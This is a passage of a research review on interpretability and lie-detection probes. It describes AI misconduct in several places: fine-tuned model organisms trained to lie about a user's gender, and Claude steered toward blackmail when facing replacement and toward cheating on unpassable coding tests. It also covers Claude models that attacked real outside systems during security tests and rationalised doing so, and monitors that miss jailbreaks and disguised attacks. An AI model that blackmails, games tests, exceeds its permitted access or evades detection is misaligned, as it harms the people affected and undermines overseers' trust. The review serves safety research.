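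Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work and found that the released code did not set the threshold as described. The threshold was meant to be the score that 1 per cent of ordinary replies exceeded, but the code pooled the tokens from all those replies and used the score that 1 per cent of tokens exceeded. When the threshold was set as described, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent, although the probe's scores were unchanged. The corrected threshold caught fewer lies, so it must have been higher, and the original must have flagged more than the intended 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

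### Other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The AUROC averaged only 0.689. It was 0.984 when the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.518 when the model deliberately underperformed. On one set where the prompt pressured the model to contradict known facts, it was 0.374, which means the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The change of model may explain some of the gap between these results and the original ones.

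Despite the poor scores, the activations contained information that distinguished the replies. When the researchers trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, nine of the ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993, though they may have relied on superficial features of each dataset. The probe for instructed deception had mostly learned to detect something other than what distinguished these replies.

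What the probe detected depended largely on the wording of the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. The layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens together explained less than 6 per cent. A prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on the pressure test from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose these prompts after seeing the results. A single prompt chosen in advance on separate examples reached only 0.721.

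Earlier work cited by Natarajan and colleagues found that probes of this kind also often flag harmless fiction and role play. A probe that responds to invention or pretence could do well on a test where every invented statement is a lie, but misjudge a large amount of ordinary use. As before, bland controls may not reveal this flaw, because replies to simple instructions may contain too little fiction.

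### Lies that a model learned in training

A model that follows an instruction to lie may do so differently from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues compared the two. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. A detector that labels every reply the same way scores 0.5. On instructed lies, the probe described above had a median score of 0.84 across 31 models, and it tended to do better on more capable models.

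They then fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to make 13 model organisms. One had learned to treat every user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine forms, and in its written reasoning it attributed this to the user's gender. When asked directly what the user's gender was, it reasoned that it should deny knowing and then did so.

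| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The figures are median balanced accuracies. The researchers trained a new detector for each model organism, so the drop doesn't come from using a probe on a model it wasn't trained for. For the probe trained on facts, the AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. That probe still tended to score lies above honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two well.

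Cooney and colleagues also gave an unaltered Qwen model written instructions to keep the same secret about gender. The probe trained on facts again performed at chance, so the subject or style of the lie was enough to make it fail, even with the weights unchanged. The probe that used the "did you lie?" question kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version, so its drop on the organism probably came from fine-tuning. The two probes had failed on the same lies for different reasons, which comparing instructed and trained lies could not have shown on its own.

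It is also hard to know whether a model organism is lying at all. Under the usual definition, a liar believes the opposite of what they say, but a fine-tuned model may only have learned to produce certain words. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them. For instance, an earlier organism that was supposed to treat users as women treated them as men in 23 per cent of new situations. Cooney and colleagues trained corresponding versions of two Qwen models, which used the intended gender in 60 and 78 per cent of cases.

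To establish these beliefs, the researchers kept only runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. A detector that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far above the others, but the researchers acknowledge that their selection favoured it. The test contained no lies that a reader of the reasoning would miss. Researchers who plant a fault therefore know what they trained the model to do, but they may still not know what happens inside the model when it does so.

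### From training data to production traffic

Google DeepMind had a more practical reason to test probes on ordinary use, because it wanted to run them on Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harmful requests rather than failures of the model, but the problem is similar because the probes are trained on a selected sample, and nearly all the requests they process in use are harmless.

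The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. They trained on harmless requests from one Google product and tested on requests from another. They set the threshold using general conversation but measured false alarms on requests about code, which are easier to confuse with attacks. They also tested long prompts, jailbreaks, and conversations that became harmful over several turns. The training requests were short, while the long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers made these long prompts by adding whole codebases to real requests, so they only approximated natural ones.

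Length caused the worst failures. The table shows what percentage of attacks each kind of probe missed and what percentage of ordinary requests it flagged.

| How the probe combines token scores | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average weighted towards relevant tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
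| Highest score | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a harmful request in a long input. Suppose that the request has 200 tokens scoring 4 each, that harmless tokens score −1, and that the probe flags any average above zero. On its own, the request averages 4 and is flagged. Adding 899,800 tokens of harmless code lowers the average to −0.999, so the probe misses the request even though the harmful tokens still score 4 each.

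Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing one, while a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59 per cent chance. As a compromise, a probe can average scores over short stretches and take the highest average. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe of this kind for further tests. Training on long prompts also helped, cutting the share of long attacks that the weighted average missed to 1.3 per cent, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

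Other differences were harder to overcome. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data had included such conversations. It also missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. It did best when a language model checked the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of the total.

Kramár and colleagues report that these findings helped Google to deploy probes in Gemini, so a probe trained on selected examples can be useful in ordinary operation. They achieved this by measuring errors on harmless traffic and redesigning the probe when it failed. The same approach would be much harder for deception, because an expert can recognise a harmful request by reading it but may be unable to tell a subtle lie from an honest answer.

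### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) provides the most direct comparison between planted faults and natural behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) developed the four-step method in Anthropic's fellows programme to find out what causes odd behaviour in unaltered models.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
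2. **Screen.** Another model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour, provided that it occurs in at least 30 per cent of them.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent makes between 5 and 15 edits to the prompt, collects new answers after each edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

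In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code that contained a function with parameters called "max" and "min". The function returned a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 answers Gemma said that it went only up to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had misled the model.

The experiments change only the prompt, so they provide a known answer without altering the model. Karvonen and colleagues treated the agent's written explanations as fallible and used only the measured effects to build claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed it by at least 50 points and false if the change was 15 points or less. They then filtered out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once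 and effects they couldn't reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

The researchers tested whether interpretability tools would help another AI agent judge these claims. Every agent saw the transcript. Some could also query a tool that read Gemma's activations (an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder) up to five times. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that an agent rated a true claim as more likely than a false one.

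| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat reading the transcript, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of them. The result was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and without the last two filters. It didn't help to allow more requests to the tools or to have another Claude model try overnight to find better prompts and settings.

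The behaviours in CHIVE are still not a representative sample of what Gemma does, since a model selected them for being unexpected. They are failures and oddities that arose without anyone altering Gemma or, in most cases, trying to provoke it. The null result therefore shows that performance already drops between planted faults and natural ones, before anyone has tried to extend the findings to normal answers.

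### Why planted faults are easier to find

The tools did affect the agents' judgements. When Gemma misdescribed the function, the NLA's description mentioned a random number between "min" and "max", which helped the agent identify the misleading names. But errors offset such successes. In another case, Gemma had to use a tool that looks up people who broadcast on the streaming site Twitch. The user named nobody, and Gemma entered "xqc", a famous streamer's name. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool, and the behaviour vanished when the researchers changed that setting. The agent that saw only the transcript noticed the copying, but the agent with the NLA concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known example, because the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers.

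Karvonen and colleagues found a general pattern behind such cases, in which the NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour but almost never connected them. The descriptions that the agent requested stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour, but also for 30 per cent of those that didn't. Adding these hints to the transcript-based predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

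The cause of a planted fault is usually missing from the prompt. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to keep the word "gold" secret. If a tool detects "gold" in the activations during a conversation that never mentions it, the investigator can be fairly sure the word is important. This requires no information about causes, because anything out of place is suspicious. When Gemma misreads a function, however, the cause is in the prompt, along with hundreds of other words that the tool also detects. The investigator needs to know which of them affected the answer, and the tools don't show this.

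A good guess at the cause of a model's behaviour did not require access to its activations, at least in four case studies from the original NLA work that Karvonen and colleagues re-examined. This matters because a defender of the tools could say that they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. The case studies included the English questions that Claude answered in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training had ended before the NLA work appeared, and asked for five possible causes. For the language switching, Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which could have influenced the wording.

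Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agents only to read activations, because steering or patching the model would have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. The null result is therefore no evidence against the interventions that support the stronger findings in interpretability. The activations may also contain the information needed for the predictions in a form that current tools don't reveal, or finding it may require studying the model's weights or circuits.

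### Using the tools where nobody can check them

Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, which report its tests of new models. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues explain why their result may not carry over to this work. Most behaviours in CHIVE were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, whereas a system card might discuss a model that writes code to fool the program grading it. A model may represent such a plan more clearly than it represents the influence of a parameter's name. Investigators also tend to report tool outputs that are unusually specific or surprising, and these may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE.

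The claims are often of a different kind too. A system card may report that the model regarded getting around a restriction as legitimate, which describes the model's state but not what it would have done otherwise. Detecting that state can be valuable in itself. But, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, readers find such a statement reassuring because it suggests that the model would have respected the restriction if it had considered getting around it illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and the CHIVE results give little reason to accept it based on activation readings alone.

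In a comment on a repost of the announcement, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says that CHIVE favours methods that need no access to the model's internals, because it can include only behaviour whose cause shows up when someone edits the prompt. The researcher adds that the case for interpretability is strongest where editing the prompt is impractical. For example, to find out whether a model refrained from killing someone only because it recognised a test, researchers would need a version of the test that looked real, which is very hard to make. The researcher had still thought the tools might help in CHIVE, and became less confident in them when they did not.

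This is a reasonable defence of continuing to use the tools, but it also means their most important uses have the least evidence behind them. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also recommend separating what a tool revealed from what was already visible in the transcript. Most case studies in system cards don't make this comparison, so readers generally can't tell how much of the evidence came from the tool.

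## Case studies of errors that did and did not reveal a normal mechanism

Reading activations did not help AI agents explain Gemma's natural errors, but researchers have explained some errors in other models by tracing a mechanism in detail and then intervening on it. A few of these studies also examined inputs the model handled correctly, so we can check whether the mechanism behind the error is part of normal operation.

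### Invented answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the difference to a circuit that controls whether the model attempts an answer.

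Researchers replaced Haiku's MLP layers with a more interpretable stand-in containing 30 million features. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which map how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. Because the graphs describe the stand-in, the researchers tested them by changing the features in Haiku itself.

The researchers began with a correct refusal. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of such a person. The graph contained "can't answer" features that receive input from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for names in general also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the refusal. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features,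 and Haiku replied "Basketball".

Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

The researchers had therefore already traced the circuit in a correct refusal and a correct answer before they examined the invented paper. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and turning them down far enough made Haiku refuse. On the Batson question, none of these features was active, and turning them on made Haiku invent an answer. The likely explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to suppress the refusal even though it could not recall a paper.

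This is good evidence for the activity claim, at least on these prompts, but the evidence for the share claim is weaker. Turning on the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It calls its examples "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The figure covers every behaviour studied, including arithmetic and poetry. If it also held for hallucinations, and every explained hallucination involved this circuit, the circuit could be responsible for anything between a quarter of hallucinations and all of them.

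This selection bias differs from the bias of studying only failures. The researchers selected cases their tools could explain, which affects correct answers as much as errors, so adding normal runs does not remove the bias. If the other three quarters of prompts involve messier mechanisms, the published cases make the model look simpler than it is.

### Breaking down on a repeated word

When asked to repeat a word many times, some language models eventually drift into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the attention sink. That mechanism also operates on ordinary text, even though a prompt that repeats one word a thousand times is nothing like ordinary use.

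An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. Earlier research had found that sinks help models write fluently, perhaps because they absorb attention that an attention head does not need to give to other tokens.

Yona and colleagues found that models create the attention sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token as different from the rest. In one of the next layers, one or two neurons respond to this mark by making the token's activation very large, which attracts attention in later layers.

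In Llama 2, the marking relies on heads that prefer to attend to tokens unlike the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it can attend only to itself, and this sets it apart. A long repetition creates almost the same situation. An attention head's output for a token is, up to a final transformation, a weighted average over that token and the tokens before it:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

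The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, and v₁ to vₙ are the values computed from each token. In these models, a token's position affects the weights but not the values. If every token is "poem", all the values in the first layer are the same, so their weighted average is the same for a thousand copies as for one. Any words before the repetition still affect the average, but less and less as the repetition continues. If a head spread its attention evenly, five earlier words would receive half of it after five repetitions and about 1 per cent after 500.

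Yona and colleagues proved that as a word is repeated more times, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of that word alone. The first layer therefore marks each repeated word as if it were the first token in a text, and the repeated words attract the attention that normally goes to the first token.

There is strong evidence that the same neurons operate on normal text. The researchers identified candidate neurons by how much they contributed to the first token's activation, without using the failures. Setting these neurons to zero shrank the unusually large activations on both the first token and the repeated ones. They found such neurons in four models, although the number of repetitions needed to create a false sink ranged from 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3.

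They also wrote a patch that holds the neuron at its usual low value on every token after the first. In their examples, patched models kept repeating the word as asked. Across three models and five standard benchmarks, the patch changed scores by −1.8 to +1.0 percentage points.

The neuron may still matter in normal use, because the patch leaves it unchanged on the first token, where it normally operates. The benchmarks show only that the models can do without it on later tokens. Yona and colleagues' ablation measured the size of activations, not the quality of the text, so the evidence that the sink matters for ordinary writing comes from the earlier research.

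The explanation of the failure is also incomplete. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create a sink in Llama 2, and the other models' first layers did not behave the same way. The researchers don't know how false sinks lead some models to output what seems to be their training data.

### Adversarial images

The same question arose earlier in research on image classifiers. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns that classifiers also use on ordinary images. Many researchers had regarded the errors as aberrations.

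In their paper, a feature is any function of the image, which is broader than a direction in a model's activations. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

average over images x of y·f(x) > 0

so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is also robust if it remains useful after someone has altered every image in the most damaging way allowed. Some features are useful but not robust, such as faint patterns that people don't notice but that still predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier has no reason to ignore them.

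To test this, the researchers altered ordinary images so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class, then changed the label to match. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection.

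| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the hardest test because every dog gets the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned to recognise visible dogs would mislabel ordinary ones. The 43.7 per cent score must therefore come largely from faint patterns that the alterations introduced.

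Part of the result with random classes may be an artefact. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features in the altered images could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy. This objection is weaker for the result in the last row, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

These experiments tested transfer from errors to ordinary inputs quite directly, since a classifier trained only on another classifier's errors could correctly label many ordinary images. But they don't show how much the original classifier relied on the faint patterns, which is hard to measure. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier trained on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust features scored 84.5 per cent on ordinary images. One trained on images rebuilt from a standard classifier's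 features, most of them apparently not robust, scored 81.5 per cent, and normal training gave 94.1 per cent. Either kind of feature is enough for most images, so the share each contributes when both are present is not clearly defined.

### Errors that teach nothing about ordinary images

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images carry no such information. The usual method alters an image x to reduce L(f, x, target), the loss that measures how far the classifier f is from giving the wrong label the attacker wants. Nakkiran instead reduced

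L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other classifiers trained for the same task from different random starting points. The second term favours alterations that fool f but leave the other classifiers unaffected.

The resulting images fooled the classifier f 98.6 per cent of the time, but they gave a newly trained classifier the same wrong answer only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for images made by the usual method. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment in which each image's original class determines its new label. Training on the new kind of image gave an accuracy of 2.5 per cent on ordinary images, compared with 23.7 per cent for the usual kind, because the classifier had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

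Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result but replied that they had never claimed all adversarial images exploit useful features, and that their argument needed only some to do so. Nakkiran concluded that the answer depends on how researchers find the errors.

Crawford and colleagues measured the mix of attacks that exploit a quirk of one classifier and attacks that resemble a real change of class. For each successful attack, they compared how four similar classifiers responded to the image before and after the alteration. They divided this difference by the typical difference in responses to real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the alteration barely changed the other classifiers' responses, so it exploited a quirk of the attacked classifier. A score near 1 means that it changed their responses about as much as a real change of class would.

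| Largest change to any pixel, as a share of its full range | Attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but a researcher who collected errors caused by the smallest alterations would conclude that about half were quirks, while one who allowed larger alterations would find almost none.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how useful the faint patterns are by training models on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They used four training methods, three of which learn without labels. On CIFAR-10, with the worst-performing method for each type of feature, robust features gave 79 per cent of the accuracy that the method achieved on ordinary images, and non-robust features gave 31 per cent. The researchers concluded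 that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This is a reason to doubt that the patterns carry much information about the objects in the pictures, but a shortcut is still part of how the classifier that learned it normally works.

### A feature that tracked failure without causing it

In the audit of GPT-2 small described earlier, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared failures with successes and still found a misleading "cryptographic keys" feature, which responded to the word "keys" in Mary-and-John prompts.

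The researchers tested 24,576 features and applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The feature's average activity in failures and successes differed by almost three standard deviations, and it passed the test along with 145 others. But most of the failures came from prompts that mentioned keys, so any feature that responded to the word would have distinguished failures from successes. When the researchers left those prompts out, only five features passed, although the test was also less sensitive with just 19 failures remaining.

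When the researchers removed the feature, accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, a difference of one prompt in 45. That is too small to suggest that the feature was helping, but if it had been the main cause of the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5 per cent that the model achieved on the other prompts. However, the researchers removed the feature at only one layer, and they point out that the damage may happen in an earlier one.

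The feature ranked first in only one of five sets of prompts, but the leading group of features was fairly consistent, which makes the unstable ranking less damaging. The features that ranked first in the other four sets had ranked second, third and fifth in the original set, with almost the same scores as the top feature.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict failure. A classifier using the sparse autoencoder's top 100 features had an AUROC of 0.927, and one using the model's raw activations had 0.929. The sparse autoencoder provided names for what was in the activations but did not make failures easier to predict.

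In a sense, this study did find a feature that operates normally, since its published label came from language models' descriptions of what it responds to in other text. But the researchers could not show that the feature caused the errors. Showing that a feature is active in ordinary behaviour and showing that it explains a failure therefore require separate evidence.

### Starting from ordinary text

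In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) defined features without using any failures, checked them on ordinary text, and only then looked for them in misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character experienced the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over the stories for an emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

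v(emotion) = average activation for that emotion − average activation for all emotions

The researchers then removed the parts of each direction that matched the main variation in emotionally neutral transcripts. Because Claude had written the stories to order, they were a selected sample, so the researchers tested the directions on large collections of other documents and found that each was active on text about its emotion. The directions were also active on everyday requests that never named an emotion. For example, the "desperate" direction was active when a user described losing their savings and receiving an eviction notice.

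The directions also affected choices that had nothing to do with misconduct. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71). Steering with that direction raised ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. The experiment tested only stated preferences between short descriptions.

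In one of the misconduct tests, Claude learns that a company will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers added or subtracted each direction at 5 per cent of the typical activation size.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

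A similar pattern appeared in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. With twice as much steering, Claude cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when steered towards it. In one example of cheating while steered towards "desperate", Claude's writing showed no sign of desperation.

This design avoids the main problem with the "keys" feature. Nobody chose the "desperate" direction because it distinguished blackmail from good behaviour, so its link with blackmail is unlikely to result from searching thousands of features. The checks on ordinary text also show that the direction is active when a user has been evicted, so it does not respond only to misconduct.

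It is less clear how much desperation contributes to blackmail when nobody steers the model. Steering away from "desperate" eliminated blackmail, which suggests some dependence, but steering towards either "happy" or "sad" also reduced it, so a lower rate does not identify a single cause. In unsteered runs, the "desperate" direction was more active on versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, but there were only six versions. The experiment also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone, so the result comes from a model that differs somewhat from the one people used.

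### Which errors reflected normal operation

How strange a failing input looked to a person was a poor guide to whether the failure revealed a normal mechanism. A word repeated a thousand times activated neurons that normally respond to the start of a text, even though such an input looks bizarre. Nakkiran's images looked ordinary but exploited quirks with no detectable role in recognising ordinary images. A better guide is whether the failing input produces a condition inside the model that ordinary inputs also produce. For example, Llama 2's first layer responds to a long repetition much as it does to a first token, and Karpathy's name activates some of the same features as Michael Jordan's.

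In both of those cases, the researchers could describe what the mechanism normally does, and the error followed from that description. If recognising a name suppresses a default refusal, the model should sometimes invent facts about people it has heard of but knows little about. The failures linked to the "keys" feature have no similar explanation, since there is no obvious reason why representing the word "keys" would make the model miss the right name.

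How closely the search for errors was fitted to one model also matters. Nakkiran looked for alterations that would fool a single classifier, and the resulting errors revealed nothing about ordinary images. Alterations that also fooled separately trained classifiers usually contained patterns that helped classify ordinary images. Yona et al. found sink neurons in four language models, so these neurons are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Lindsey et al. and Sofroniew et al. each studied only one model, so their results lack this support.

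None of the explanations that carried over to ordinary behaviour were based on failures alone. Researchers identified the refusal circuit from a correct refusal and a correct answer, the sink neurons from the first token, and the emotion directions from stories. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary images. These cases are therefore evidence that normal mechanisms can explain errors. They are much weaker evidence of how often a mechanism identified only from errors would turn out to be normal. A few published cases could not establish that rate anyway, because researchers are more likely to publish explanations that worked.

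## Investigations of real incidents: what a few transcripts show about a model

Researchers who publish case studies can choose errors that their tools explain well, but incident investigators have to explain whatever happened, often from a single run. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked the real computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access.

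The four incidents involved only seven runs, four of which were repeats of one test by the same model. The most serious was a run of almost 1,900 actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic studied it by reading the model's written reasoning, asking the model questions partway through, reading its activations and replaying edited versions of the transcript. Anthropic then built simulated tests to see whether the same behavior occurred elsewhere.

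### How Anthropic searched for incidents

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

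Seven runs in 481 million understates how often these models misbehave when they have the chance. The initial scan found no sign of internet access in about 98 per cent of the transcripts, so most runs offered no opportunity to attack a real system. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the model could reach outside systems and could not finish its task by permitted means, but Anthropic doesn't give that number.

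### The withdrawn claim about what the models believed

Anthropic published the first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. It said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

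In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the conduct to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions.

The July account also compared the three models. The newest, an internal research model, had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better. Anthropic later replayed this run many times from the moment of recognition, each for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so the July account had presented an unlikely outcome as the model's response.

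Even the 5.5 per cent figure does not show how long the model would have continued. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

### Signs of doubt in the activations

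Anthropic used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, to look for signs that Mythos 5's internal state differed from what it wrote. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps", for example, suggests that the model is in a state that often precedes that word, even if it writes something else.

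| Reading from Mythos 5 | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty elevated while the model called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA signal that the environment was real, while the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| NLA signal of rationalisation in answers that called its actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given for this model |

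The T-lens result has the best comparison, but most of the uncertainty also appears in the control, and the excess is only between three and four positions in every hundred. Anthropic does not describe the control sentences, so it is hard to judge whether they were equally likely to contain words such as "probably" for unrelated reasons.

For the second result, the researchers checked that the nearby text did not mention that anything was real or question the simulation, because an NLA might otherwise just repeat the text. But NLAs also invent details, so readers need to know how often they produce a "this is real" signal when the environment is simulated. The word "real" is ambiguous too. In one example, the model's reasoning referred to a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one as having loaded, which might only mean that the page worked.

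The rationalisation signal had to appear in at least three of five NLA readings of an answer, on at least ten tokens each time. The NLA sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that the NLA may simply have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have continued the task afterwards.

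Anthropic did compare the internal research model's answers when it continued the task and when it stopped. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not act against a real target and then carried on, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated. Ten of these answers contained a stable rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

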